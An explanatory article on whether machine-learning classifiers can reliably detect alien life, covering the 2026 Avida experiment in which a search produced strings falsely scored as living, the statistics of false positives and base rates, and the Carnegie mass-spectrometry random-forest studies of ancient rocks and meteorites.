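# Can AI recognise alien life? The 2026 study of false positives in machine-learning life detectors

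## The July 2026 finding and the terms needed to follow it

Astrobiology is the study of how life begins and where else in the universe it might exist. Some astrobiologists now use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to distinguish traces of life from the products of ordinary chemistry. In July 2026 Michigan State University publicised an experiment that bears on how far to trust such software beyond Earth.

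Ankit Gupta, a doctoral student in computer science, and Christoph Adami, a computational biologist, trained a program to distinguish short strings of computer code that can copy themselves, which stand in for life, from inert strings that cannot. In *Can AI Detect Life?* (2026), Gupta and Adami report that the program sorted 99.97% of ordinary test examples correctly. They then took arbitrary strings, changed them one instruction at a time, and kept only the changes that raised the program's confidence that the string was alive. In the main experiment, every such search ended at a string that the program labelled alive with near-total confidence, but none of these strings could copy itself.

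The study tested strings of code from Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. It did not test rocks, gases or spectra. Gupta and Adami write that for detectors that work on chemical data, the study "can only suggest a vulnerability". The university's news release, Smith's *It’s disturbingly easy to trick AI into seeing aliens* (2026), makes a stronger claim, quoting Adami on "a very serious vulnerability", and Popular Science ran the story under the headline *AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life*. The main questions are whether strings of code are enough like chemistry for the result to apply to chemical detectors, and whether a failure that took a deliberate search to find matters much for planetary samples, which are not produced by such a search.

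### Why the evidence is indirect

A rover that photographed microbes inside a rock would more or less settle whether it had found life, but few searches will be so direct. *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* (Cooper, 2026) mentions the atmosphere of Venus, the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa and planets around other stars as places where researchers will have to infer life from chemistry, often from mass spectra, which record the masses of the molecules in a sample.

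A rock on Mars shows how hard that inference can be. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover found a reddish rock, nicknamed Cheyava Falls, with pale spots that contained two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. On Earth, vivianite often forms around decaying organic matter, and some microbes produce greigite. But heat, acid or certain organic compounds can also produce these minerals without life. According to JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), the rocks show no sign of great heat or acidity, and nobody knows whether the organic compounds present could have produced the minerals at low temperatures. After a year of study, the mission's project scientist, Katie Stack Morgan, said that the non-living explanations were less likely but that the team could not rule them out.

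A biosignature is a substance, object or pattern that researchers take as evidence of past or present life. In *Deciphering Biosignatures in Planetary Contexts* (2019), Chan, Hinman and colleagues include molecules and minerals among the substances, fossils among the objects, and the relative amounts of related organic compounds among the patterns. Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence must be. NASA's Astrobiology Roadmap reserves the word for things whose origin "specifically requires a biological agent", but *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) notes that many astrobiologists use it more loosely. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) includes any signal that a living process has some chance of producing, and adds that a biosignature therefore "does not imply life". The looser sense is the practical one for discussing false alarms, because a false biosignature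 would be a contradiction under the strict definition.

Chan and colleagues say the value of a biosignature depends on how likely life is to produce it and how unlikely everything else is to produce it. Non-living sources usually cause the difficulty. Kipping (2026) recounts in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* that in 2020 researchers proposed phosphine, a gas of phosphorus and hydrogen, as a sign of life with no known non-living source on rocky planets. Another team soon presented evidence of phosphine on Venus, and within a few years chemists had described several ways to make it without life, including volcanic chemistry. Earth is also a poor place to learn what lifeless chemistry looks like, because microbes have been everywhere on its surface for billions of years. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that virtually everything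 there might bear some biological influence unless someone can establish otherwise.

### One example of life

All known life shares one biochemistry, so researchers cannot tell which of its features are necessary and which are accidents of Earth's history. In *A Discussion on the Chemical Origins of Life*, a published workshop discussion (Rahm, Cleland and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Carol Cleland attributes this to the lack of a universal theory of life. She argues that because organisms adapt to their surroundings, life in a very strange place should have very different characteristics, and a checklist based on life on Earth could miss it.

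An agnostic biosignature is a sign of life meant to work even if alien life has a different biochemistry from ours. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) presents such signatures as a way to continue the search while the theory is missing. One candidate is molecular complexity, because large amounts of a molecule that takes many steps to build are hard to explain without life. Another is a strong preference for one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. Specialists disagree even about what kind of molecule to look for. In the same workshop, the chemist Martin Rahm argued that a very simple molecule could be just as telling. His example was a hypothetical four-atom form of nitrogen so rich in energy that no lifeless process could plausibly let it accumulate.

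It is doubtful that any signature can be wholly agnostic. *Energy-ordered resource stratification as an agnostic signature of life* says that every proposal assumes something about metabolism, shape or chemistry. In their experiment, Gupta and Adami assume that all life stores information in unbranched chains built from several kinds of unit, as DNA does.

Machine learning appeals to researchers in this position because they don't have to choose the telltale feature in advance. They can measure thousands of features in samples of known origin and use software to find the combination that separates biotic samples (made by living things) from abiotic ones (made without them). Scharf (2026), in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, considers such methods well suited to the multifaceted chemical patterns that astrobiologists now look for, but warns that the field's datasets are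 still modest. Even a larger dataset would have the same underlying limitation, because every biotic sample in it would come from Earth.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to assign new ones to categories. The main classifier in the Michigan State experiment was a neural network, which is essentially a long formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, the network computes an answer for each example, and an algorithm measures how far the answers are from the correct labels and changes the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. After enough rounds, most of the answers match the labels.

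A match on the training examples proves little, since the network may have memorised them. Developers therefore divide their examples into separate sets before they start. They fit the numbers on the training set, use a validation set to compare versions and decide what to change, and keep a test set aside for a final check on examples that played no part in any of those decisions. Google's *Datasets*, part of an introductory course, adds that the test set should be large, contain no duplicates of training examples, and resemble the data the program will handle in use. The developer of a spam filter can meet the last condition by collecting recent mail, but the developer of a detector for Martian life has no such option, because there are no confirmed Martian organisms to collect.

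The 99.97% accuracy comes from a test set of this kind. Gupta and Adami drew the test examples in the same way as the training examples, whereas the strings the network did poorly on came from a search for high scores. Smith's news release obscures this difference by contrasting the accuracy with poor results on examples the network "had never seen before". The test examples were also new to the network.

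### Confidence and thresholds

A classifier usually outputs a score. Its confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it assigns to its answer. To turn the score into a yes or no, the user sets a decision threshold, and every input that scores above it gets the label, such as "living" or "spam". Gupta and Adami set theirs at 0.5 for the test. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms and increases misses.

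The same Google lesson cautions that "the probability score is not reality", because training fits the formula to a limited collection of examples, but the formula returns a number for any input in the right format. Suppose a classifier is trained on rocks from Earth, and all the samples rich in a certain compound are biotic. The classifier could learn to raise its score with the amount of that compound. A lifeless rock from elsewhere with ten times more of the compound than any training sample might then score even closer to 1, although no example tested the rule in that range. A classifier with only two categories also can't indicate that an input resembles neither, because the probabilities of "living" and "not living" must add up to 1 and so can't both be low.

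A detector can therefore give a high confidence score without any relevant evidence. Raising the threshold does little to prevent this kind of error, because a lifeless sample that scores 0.9999 will pass whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.95.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a non-living sample that the classifier labels as living. A false negative is a living sample that it labels as non-living. In fieldwork the causes can lie outside the software: *An Alternative Approach for Assessing Biogenicity* counts contamination that researchers mistake for a biosignature among the false positives. Instruments can err in the other direction too. NASA's Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, carried a device that found no organic molecules, and NASA treated the result as evidence against life there. Later missions did find organic molecules. The Viking device, as Cleland recounts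 in the workshop discussion, had not been sensitive enough. (Whether Viking also missed life is another question, and an open one.)

The invented counts below are for a classifier that has labelled 200 samples, half of them living.

| | Sample is living | Sample is not living |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label: living | 90 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Classifier's label: not living | 10 false negatives | 95 true negatives |

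Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, which makes 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. Google's course sets out the other usual measures, and each answers a narrower question:

- Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct: 90 / (90 + 5), or about 95%.
- Recall is the share of living samples that the classifier finds: 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-living samples that it wrongly labels as living: 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%.

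Precision is the measure that matters most to anyone about to announce the discovery of alien life, but it is also the one whose laboratory value is least likely to hold on another planet.

### The base rate

The base rate is the share of all samples that are living, before any test is run. In the table it is one half, because the imaginary researchers chose equal numbers of each kind. If they ran the same classifier on 10,000 samples of which only 100 were living, it would find 90 of the living ones (90% recall) and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 lifeless ones (a 5% false positive rate). Only 90 of its 585 positive labels would be correct, so precision would fall from 95% to about 15% even though the classifier had not changed. Accuracy would rise slightly, to about 95%. A program that labelled every sample "not living" would be 99% accurate but useless, because it would never detect life.

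In general, for a recall r, a false positive rate q and a base rate b,

precision = r × b / (r × b + q × (1 − b)).

When b is small, the false positives, q × (1 − b), outnumber the true positives unless q is even smaller. In the example above, the classifier would need a false positive rate below 1% for even half of its positive labels to be correct. If b is zero because the planet is lifeless, every positive label is false, regardless of how the classifier performed on the test set.

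Nobody knows b for life beyond Earth. Kipping's paper on surveys of distant planets treats the false positive rate as unknown too. He assumes a perfect instrument and lets f be the share of planets with a signal that life produced, and C the chance that some lifeless process produces the same signal. A planet then gives a positive result with probability 1 − (1 − f)(1 − C). A run of positives could mean that life is common, but it fits equally well with some common lifeless chemistry that no one has thought of. Without strong assumptions about f or C, Kipping finds that a survey would need at least about 10,000 planets before it could yield strong evidence of life, which he defines as odds of more than 10 to 1 from the data. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA hopes to launch in the 2040s, would survey about 25. His calculation involves no machine learning, so a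 better classifier would not remove the difficulty.

### Apples and bananas

All the figures in the table rest on the assumption that new samples resemble the old ones. An out-of-distribution sample is one unlike those the classifier was trained on. In Cooper's article, Adami gives the example of a program that learns to recognise fruit from pictures of apples. It can almost always pick out the fruit from a mixture of apples and things that are not food. If bananas replace the apples, it starts to make mistakes, because its training included no long yellow objects. "You need to know your training data," Adami told Cooper, adding that with extraterrestrial life no one can guarantee that the new data will match it.

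A rejected banana is a false negative, a missed life form. The Michigan State experiment concerns false positives, which in the fruit example would be something like the program labelling a red rubber ball as an apple. A false positive does not require an alien organism. A lifeless mixture that no laboratory on Earth has ever produced would also be out of distribution, and other planets may well hold plenty of those. Gupta and Adami make the related point that accuracy on a balanced test set does not show how confidence behaves far from the training data. The 5% false positive rate in the table applies to the kinds of lifeless samples the researchers happened to collect. The rate could be higher or lower for other kinds, and the test set cannot show which.

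## 1993 to 2021: a digital world in which every short self-copying program is known

To measure how a classifier treats unfamiliar lifeless samples, a researcher needs many samples that are known to be lifeless. The digital world Avida can supply them as short programs, whereas no collection of rocks offers enough. By 2021 Adami's group had run every possible Avida program of nine instructions and recorded which ones could copy themselves.

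### How Avida works

Avida descends from a computer game called Core War, in which rival programs try to shut each other down inside a shared memory. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen noticed that the most successful programs were the ones that copied themselves. He built a version with unreliable copying so that the programs could evolve, but they soon wrote over one another until none could reproduce. Thomas Ray's Tierra did better the next year by making each program reserve memory before writing to it. Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began work on Avida in the summer of 1993, according to *Avida*, a guide to the software by Ofria and Wilke.

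An Avida program is a string of instructions, usually drawn from a set of 26 that researchers write as the letters a to z. Any string will run, although most achieve nothing. Each program has its own simulated processor, with a few places to store numbers and four pointers called heads. The instruction head marks the instruction to carry out next, the read head marks the one to copy, the write head marks where the copy goes, and the flow head marks a place to jump to. The processor works through the string in order and returns to the start after the last instruction, unless an instruction sends it elsewhere. The letters a, b and c only modify the instruction before them or act as labels. As labels, a is matched by b, b by c, and c by a.

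The copying instruction sometimes writes a random letter instead of the right one, at a rate the experimenter chooses. These errors are the main source of mutations. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) described the first version, in which programs lived on a grid and each newborn replaced the oldest program in its immediate neighbourhood. More than 90% of mutations produced programs that could not reproduce. Because space is limited, programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

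Experimenters can also reward useful work with extra processor time. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017), a program doubled its share of processor time by performing the simplest logical operations on numbers from its surroundings, and multiplied it by 32 by performing the hardest.

### A program that copies itself

Most Avida experiments start from a replicator written by hand. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) gives a standard example with 15 instructions, wzcagczvfcaxgab.

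| Letters | Effect |
|---|---|
| w | Reserves empty memory after the end of the program |
| zca | Looks for the label ab, the partner of ca, and puts the flow head just after it, where the empty memory begins |
| gc | Moves the write head to the flow head |
| z | Has no label after it this time, so puts the flow head on the next instruction |
| v | Copies one instruction from the read head to the write head, and moves both heads forward |
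| fca | Lets the next instruction run only if the program has just copied the label ab |
| x | Splits off the copy as a new program |
| g | Sends the instruction head back to the flow head, and so back to v |
| ab | Marks the end of the program |

The program runs the loop from v to g once for each letter. Since ab comes last, the program reaches x only after copying everything.

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) write in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* that instructions interact in such complex ways that it is generally impossible to predict from a program's sequence whether it will replicate. They therefore ran each candidate. To count as a replicator, a program had to divide before it had executed 20 times as many instructions as it contained (180 for a program of nine), and its offspring had to be able to reproduce too. The second requirement was needed because many programs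 divided once into two programs that could not reproduce.

Here, a "replicator" is a program that passes both tests and so can found a growing colony. Gupta and Adami compare this criterion to the one for bacteria growing in a dish with nutrients. A replicator need not copy itself exactly. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2016) reports 75 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, with the length held fixed. Only 22 of them made perfect copies. The other 53 always produced altered offspring, which could still reproduce and eventually gave rise to an exact copier.

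The answers depend on the test's time limit. A program that needed longer to copy itself would count as inert, and Ofria and Wilke acknowledge that no cut-off can identify every non-replicator with certainty.

### A biosignature tried out on digital organisms

Researchers had already used Avida to test life detection 15 years before the Michigan State experiment. In *Monomer Abundance Distribution Patterns as a Universal Biosignature* (2011), Dorn, Nealson and Adami proposed that life can be recognised by the proportions of its building blocks, or monomers. Lifeless chemistry mostly makes small molecules that form easily. Organisms use energy to make whichever molecules help them survive, including large ones that take a lot of energy to make, so the mixture around them should differ from what chemistry alone would leave.

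They first checked this by comparing published measurements of amino acids, the units of proteins. 125 came from soils, sediments and natural waters, and about 30 came from meteorites and from laboratory experiments that made amino acids without life, mostly with electric sparks. Glycine and alanine, the two smallest amino acids, dominated the lifeless samples, and many heavier ones were scarce or absent. Levels of the heavier protein amino acids varied widely in the samples from Earth's biosphere but were consistently higher than in the lifeless ones. The meteorites had one anomaly, a high level of the fairly heavy amino acid glutamate. Carboxylic acids, a family that includes the fatty acids, showed a similar contrast. In spark experiments their amounts fell steeply with molecular length, whereas in sediments they peaked at 16 carbon atoms and chains with an even number of carbons were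 more common, because cells lengthen these chains two carbons at a time.

In Avida the monomers are the instructions, and that version had 29 of them. Mutation introduces all of them at the same rate, so without natural selection they should be equally common. Dorn and colleagues evolved 350 populations for 4,000 generations each, starting from two very different ancestors and using seven mutation rates. Nearly all developed a similar profile. The NAND instruction, which programs need for the rewarded calculations, became common, while instructions that are often fatal when a mutation inserts them became rare. The profile changed sharply only near the mutation rate at which populations die out, where very short programs that did no calculations took over.

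In a further experiment, the researchers heavily mutated a grid of inert code and added a working replicator at intervals. At first every replicator died. When they lowered the mutation rate far enough, one established a population, and the characteristic profile then appeared. When they raised the rate again, the population died out and the instructions returned to equal proportions.

Dorn and Adami (2011), in *Robust Monomer-Distribution Biosignatures in Evolving Digital Biota*, tested whether the profile depends on mutation supplying all the instructions equally, which real chemistry would never do. They tried 18 unequal patterns of supply, in some of which the most common instruction arose 30 times as often as the rarest. The profile largely survived, which is good evidence that selection shapes it. Using it on another planet would be harder. The experimenters knew what a lifeless Avida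 looks like because they had set the mutation rates themselves, but researchers would have to work out what lifeless chemistry produces on that planet. Dorn and colleagues accept that a search would need thorough profiles of many families of molecules.

This biosignature is also a property of a whole evolved population, so it can't show whether one particular string of nine letters is a replicator. Gupta and Adami later used classifiers to try to answer that question.

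### Running every program

Avida's designers wrote the first replicators by hand because they assumed that chance would never produce one. The odds of randomly generating a particular string of 15 letters are 1 in 26<sup>15</sup>. Adami and LaBar estimate that a thousand processors, each testing a million strings a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it. Yet when they tested a billion random strings of that length, they found 58 replicators, all different. Only some of the 15 letters have to be right, so a huge number of strings can copy themselves.

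If working programs were that common, researchers could hope to find all the short ones. Adami and LaBar ran every program of length 5 and 6, and C G and colleagues ran every program of length 7 and 8. C G and Adami did the same for length 9 in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map* (2021).

| Length | Possible programs | Replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,881,376 | 0 |
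| 6 | 308,915,776 | 0 |
| 7 | about 8 billion | 0 |
| 8 | about 209 billion | 914 |
| 9 | about 5.43 trillion | 36,171 |

The lack of replicators shorter than 8 instructions may be partly due to a limit built into the software. LaBar, Adami and Hintze, who used the same version as C G and colleagues, write that its genomes "cannot be shorter than length 8", and the version that Ofria and Wilke describe blocked any division involving a program of fewer than 10 instructions. The counts for lengths 8 and 9 don't depend on this.

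At length 9, replicators make up 36,171 / 26<sup>9</sup> of all programs, or 6.66 in a billion. That is about one in 150 million. Adami's group converts such fractions into an amount of information. For programs of length L, of which N can replicate, the information is

I = −log<sub>26</sub>(N / 26<sup>L</sup>) = L − log<sub>26</sub> N.

The logarithm has base 26 because each position has 26 possible letters, so one unit of information (a "mer") corresponds to fixing one letter. For length 9 the result is 9 − 3.2, or about 5.8 mers, which means replicators are as rare as they would be if 5.8 of the nine letters had to be right and the rest could be anything. For length 8 the result is 5.9 mers. These figures are averages over the whole set, and individual replicators tolerate very different amounts of change.

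The press article *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* says Adami and Gupta spent three months using a thousand parallel machines to ask an AI which Avida programs were alive. That time was probably spent on the search that produced the list of replicators, although no source says so outright. C G and Adami do not report how long their search took, but three months is plausible: testing 5.43 trillion programs in 90 days would require each of a thousand machines to test about 700 a second. Training small classifiers on tens of thousands of nine-letter strings would take far less computing.

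### Where the replicators are

Replicators are spread unevenly among the possible strings. Linking every two replicators that differ by a single letter sorts the 914 replicators of length 8 into 41 separate clusters. Four clusters hold almost three quarters of the replicators, while 20 contain just one each.

C G and colleagues found that all 914 replicators contain v (copy), w (reserve memory) and x (divide). The replicators fall into two families, which they named after recurring pairs of letters. About three quarters contain b, f and g, usually in the pairs fg and gb, as in wvfgjxgb. The rest contain c, h and r, with the pairs hc and rc, as in qxrchcwv. No single-letter change turns a member of one family into a member of the other.

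The two families differ in how they get the read and write heads one program-length apart before copying starts. LaBar, Hintze and Adami traced the steps in their 15-letter replicators. The fg programs run a short loop that carries both heads to the end of the program, then send the read head back to the beginning. Most hc programs move the program's length into the store that controls jumps, then make the write head jump that far. They have no short loop, so they run through their whole code repeatedly, copying as they go.

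At length 9 there are 84 clusters, and one of them dwarfs the others. C G and Adami count 27,753 replicators in it. Their figure caption gives its share as over 94%, but their own counts make it 91%, since the total for this purpose is 30,547. (That total is smaller than 36,171 because some replicators are the same loop of code with a different starting point, and the clusters count those once.)

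Even inside a cluster, most single-letter changes to a replicator stop it from replicating. A nine-letter string has 225 neighbours that differ from it by one letter (nine positions, 25 alternatives each). The most robust replicator has 74 neighbours that also replicate, so two thirds of the changes disable it, and the most fragile has none. A string can therefore be almost identical to a replicator, with all the usual letters and pairs, and still fail to replicate.

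### Can digital organisms stand in for life?

Adami justifies using Avida by what he thinks all life has in common. "Life needs to encode information," he says in Smith's release, and he and Gupta assume that all life does so in unbranched chains. An Avida program is also an unbranched chain. If alien life stored information in some other way, the comparison would be much weaker, and Gupta and Adami concede that weakening the assumption weakens their conclusions.

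Supporters also claim that Avida contains real evolution. Its programs inherit their code, vary and differ in reproductive success, so LaBar, Hintze and Adami call it an "instantiation" of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* makes a slightly different distinction, between the simulated world and the physically real programs in it. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist known for his work on evolving bacteria, tried the software over a weekend and was tempted to close his laboratory. "It just had the smell of life," he told Discover (2005). Ofria and Wilke also borrow an argument from the biologist John Maynard Smith, that biologists have only one evolving system to study, so anyone who wants general rules before interstellar travel will have to look at artificial ones.

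Adami and LaBar quote critics who complain that computational work on life's origin ignores "the specific properties of individual organic compounds and polymers". They answer that life may be a feature of any chemistry that can encode information, but that is the point in dispute. C G and colleagues admit to "running the risk of ignoring a fundamental aspect of biochemistry". They offer one piece of evidence for the comparison, which is that experiments on short molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, have also found working sequences in isolated clusters surrounded by sequences that don't work.

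*Computational Life* (2024) raises a different objection: Avida normally starts with a hand-made ancestor and so skips the step from non-life to life. This objection applies less to the exhaustive searches, which used no ancestor and tested every string.

A test of classifiers needs a rare property that depends on the exact order of the units and that researchers can check for any string. Self-copying in Avida meets these requirements, whether or not Avida programs are alive. How rare it is depends on choices by the software's designers. As Adami and LaBar point out, if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence", replicators would be very easy to find. The figure of 6.66 in a billion applies to this set of 26 instructions and is not an estimate of how often chemistry produces a molecule that can copy itself.

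## 2003 to 2025: classifiers that separate living from non-living chemistry

Before Evan Dorn looked for signs of life in Avida, he tried to get software to recognise them in real chemistry. *Principal component analysis and neural networks for detection of amino acid biosignatures* (2003), by Dorn, McDonald and colleagues, applied both techniques to amino acids. Principal component analysis replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combinations that carry most of the variation.

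The chemical reasoning was much the same as in the later Avida work. *Inhabited or Uninhabited?* (2017), a review of false biosignatures, shows why a pattern of many compounds might be safer evidence of life than any single compound. Researchers once considered porphyrins, a family of ring-shaped molecules, ideal markers of life, partly because nobody had seen them form without it. Chemists have since found non-biological routes to them.

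### Whole mixtures instead of amino acids

*Classification of the Biogenicity of Complex Organic Mixtures* (Guttenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from one family of molecules to nearly everything the team's mass spectrometer could detect. The abiotic samples were laboratory mixtures and extracts from three meteorites. The mixtures included spark-discharge products, caramelised sugar and a chemical solution left unopened for about 20 years. The biotic samples were cultured microbes, some heated to imitate ageing, and two crude oils.

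The instrument could distinguish thousands of masses in a single sample, but the team deliberately discarded most of that detail. They sorted the peaks into a grid of 5,120 cells, too coarse to recover any individual compound, and reduced the grid further with principal component analysis. A logistic regression then assigned each spectrum to one of four groups: biological, petroleum, meteorite or synthetic. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The model labelled up to 92% of the held-out spectra correctly, against about 50% for guessing.

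The two strongest components did not separate life from non-life. When plotted, the meteorites sat near the fresh microbes and the laboratory mixtures sat near the crude oil. The classifier had to find the difference in finer variation, which is unreliable with so few samples. The 56 spectra seem to have come from only 30 samples. If spectra from the same sample were in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than it looks. The 92% is also an average over all four labels, so it does not separate false alarms from misses.

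Guttenberg and colleagues accepted as fair the criticism that their samples were few and rather similar to one another, and they invited others to send samples that might contradict the result. They also used the two strongest components to generate 64 artificial spectra that changed smoothly from one type of material to another, and suggested that such spectra might help in attempts to "fool" new classifiers. Gupta and Adami did something similar with Avida programs five years later.

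### From a speck of rock to a row of numbers

James Cleaves, one of Guttenberg's co-authors, later led the first of three studies with Robert Hazen's group at the Carnegie Institution for Science in Washington. The studies used pyrolysis-gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (py-GC-MS), which suits old rocks because it can break up large, tangled organic molecules that would never evaporate whole. *Organic geochemical evidence for life in Archean rocks identified by pyrolysis–GC–MS* (Wong, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail.

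1. **Pyrolysis.** A hot coil takes 10 to 100 micrograms of the sample to 610 °C in little more than a second and holds it there for ten seconds. Large molecules break into pieces small enough to become gas.
2. **Gas chromatography.** Helium sweeps the pieces into a coated tube 30 metres long, inside an oven that warms slowly from 50 to 300 °C. Pieces that evaporate easily and cling little to the coating come out first.
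3. **Mass spectrometry.** As the pieces leave the tube, a beam of electrons gives them an electric charge and breaks them further. The instrument then records how many fragments it detects at each ratio of mass to charge.

Each sample yields a grid of 3,240 time steps by 151 masses, or 489,240 intensities, many of them zero. Software smooths the signal, subtracts the background, rescales the intensities from 0 to 1 and keeps only peaks that stand well above the noise. It also drops grid positions that hardly vary between samples or that nearly duplicate others. This left Wong and colleagues with 8,149 features, each a combination of exit time and mass. The data then form a table with a row for each sample and a column for each feature.

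Nobody has to identify a compound at any stage. This is useful when searching for life that might contain unfamiliar molecules, but it also means the columns can record things unrelated to life. Many samples contained two fatty acids found in fingerprints and in the coating of plastic sample bags, so the team cut off the part of each run where those acids come out.

### How a random forest votes

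A decision tree sorts samples by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to their features, such as whether the signal at a certain time and mass exceeds a certain level. The training algorithm selects the tests that best separate the labelled examples. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training set, so a random forest combines many trees and classifies each sample by a vote among them. Each tree is trained on a different random draw of the samples, with a small random subset of the features available at each test.

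Wong and colleagues used 1,000 decision trees. If 763 of them label a sample "meteorite", its score for that category is 0.763. The majority decides the label, but the team considered a score reliable only if it was above 0.60 or below 0.40.

The score measures agreement among trees trained on the same collection of samples. Each tree checks only whether the amount of a compound is above a cut-off, so a rock with ten times more of the compound than any training sample gets the same result as one just past the highest cut-off. An extreme amount therefore cannot keep raising the score, as it could in a formula that rises with the amount, but the forest still cannot reject a sample as unfamiliar.

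### The Carnegie studies

Cleaves, Hystad and colleagues (2023), in *A robust, agnostic molecular biosignature based on machine learning*, analysed 134 samples and reached about 90% accuracy. Their abiotic samples came from carbon-rich meteorites and laboratory syntheses. According to a NASA summary (2023), the biotic samples that the method recognised included shells, human hair and cells preserved in fine-grained rock, as well as coal and amber, which geological processes had altered.

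The forest was one of several possible classifiers for such data, and Hystad, Cleaves and colleagues (2025) trained and compared several in *Detecting Biosignatures in Complex Molecular Mixtures From Pyrolysis‐Gas Chromatography‐Mass Spectrometry Data*. In earlier work on the same question, Hystad's team concluded that the most informative features were common in biotic samples and rare in abiotic ones. If so, such a classifier works largely by detecting remnants of life and treats their absence as a sign of non-life, so it should miss life when those remnants have been destroyed.

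Wong and colleagues enlarged the collection to 406 samples. They could confidently assign 272 of them to nine categories: modern animals, modern leaves, other modern plant tissues, modern fungi, fossil microbes, fossil animals, fossil wood with coal and oil shale, meteorites, and synthetic mixtures. For each comparison, they trained a random forest on 75% of the relevant samples, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 25%.

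| Comparison | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Modern leaves against meteorites | 100% |
| Modern against fossil plant tissues | 98% |
| Fossil plant tissues against meteorites | 97% |
| Modern plants against modern animals | 95% |
| Fossil biotic samples against abiotic samples | 93% |
| Photosynthetic samples against all others | 93% |

The team compared all 36 pairs of categories and got at least 90% of the labels right in 25 of them. The weakest successful comparison was between leaves and other plant tissues, at 79%. Nine pairs failed, all involving the fossil animals (9 samples) or the fungi (16 samples). With such small groups, a random forest can score well by assigning nearly everything to the larger category. The model labelled eight of the nine fossil animals as meteorites.

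The percentages pool the samples used for training with those held back, which would normally overstate a classifier's accuracy. That seems to have made little difference here. The team also ran a cross-validation, in which they split the samples into ten groups and tested each group with a forest trained on the other nine. The accuracy for fossil biotic against abiotic samples was again about 93%.

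### The same meteorites, three different answers

Wong and colleagues built three random forests to separate biotic from abiotic samples. Each used different biotic samples but the same 77 abiotic samples (42 meteorites and 35 synthetic mixtures).

| Biotic samples used | Biotic labelled abiotic | Abiotic labelled biotic |
|---|---|---|
| Modern plants and animals | 2 of 97 | 1 of 77 |
| Ancient rocks, with coal and fossil wood | 4 of 87 | 8 of 77 |
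| Ancient shales and cherts only | 0 of 89 | 18 of 77 |

False positives rose from 1% to 23% although the lifeless material stayed the same. Fresh tissue is easy to distinguish from a meteorite. When the biotic examples are old and degraded, the random forest learns to treat much vaguer traces as evidence of life, so it also classifies some lifeless mixtures as biotic. The false positive rate of such a classifier therefore depends on which biotic samples the researchers chose for comparison.

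Wong and colleagues count fewer false positives than the table shows because they disregard wrong labels with scores near 0.5. For the forest that included coal and fossil wood, they count one false positive, a mixture from a sugar-forming reaction that scored 0.67. This count is reasonable if researchers would ignore every score between 0.40 and 0.60. By simple majority vote, the forest correctly identified 95% of the biotic samples and wrongly flagged about 10% of the abiotic ones. At those rates, if only one sample in a hundred were biotic, about 8% of the forest's positive labels would be correct.

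The forest restricted to shales and cherts misclassified five samples with scores above 0.60. Two were plastics, polystyrene and a synthetic rubber called Kraton. The other three were meteorites that had been through violent impacts, including Tissint, which came from Mars. Wong and colleagues conclude that they need more, and more varied, abiotic samples. NASA has since awarded a grant for a larger dataset.

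In their most instructive test, they gave fossil wood and coal to the random forest whose biological training samples were all modern plants and animals. It labelled 34 of the 49 samples (69%) as abiotic, despite a cross-validated accuracy of 98%. These samples came from the same planet as the training samples and largely from the same kingdom of organisms. Wong and colleagues explain that the method cannot correctly characterise types of samples that are absent from the training set.

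These errors were false negatives. To test for false positives, which matter more for a mission, one could leave out every meteorite, for example, train the forest with the synthetic mixtures as its abiotic samples, and count how many meteorites it labelled as living. All three forests were trained on both types of abiotic material, so the published error rates do not measure how often they would mistake an unfamiliar type for life.

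### Rocks 3.33 and 2.52 billion years old

The main purpose of the study was to look for life in rocks too old to contain intact biological molecules. The undisputed record of complex molecules such as lipids goes back only about 1.6 billion years. Other evidence, including microscopic fossils and carbon isotope ratios, suggests that life is more than twice as old.

Wong and colleagues cautiously called a rock's organic matter biotic only if it scored at least 0.60 in both forests trained on ancient material. Eleven samples passed, the oldest being two from the Josefsdal Chert in South Africa, which are 3.33 billion years old and scored between 0.65 and 0.77. None of the 77 abiotic samples passed, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%, and it applies only to lifeless materials like those in the collection. The paper also lists a 3.51-billion-year-old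 rock from India as a finding of life, although it is not one of the eleven.

A harder problem is that the collection contained almost no old, lifeless organic matter from Earth. Every ancient sedimentary rock in the training sets was labelled "biotic", and everything abiotic came from space or a laboratory. A forest could therefore do well by detecting the effects of burial in the Earth's crust on organic matter, whatever its origin. The forest trained on shales and cherts later labelled all 42 rocks of unknown origin it was given as biotic. This would be expected if all of them contain remains of life, but also if the forest had learned to recognise rock.

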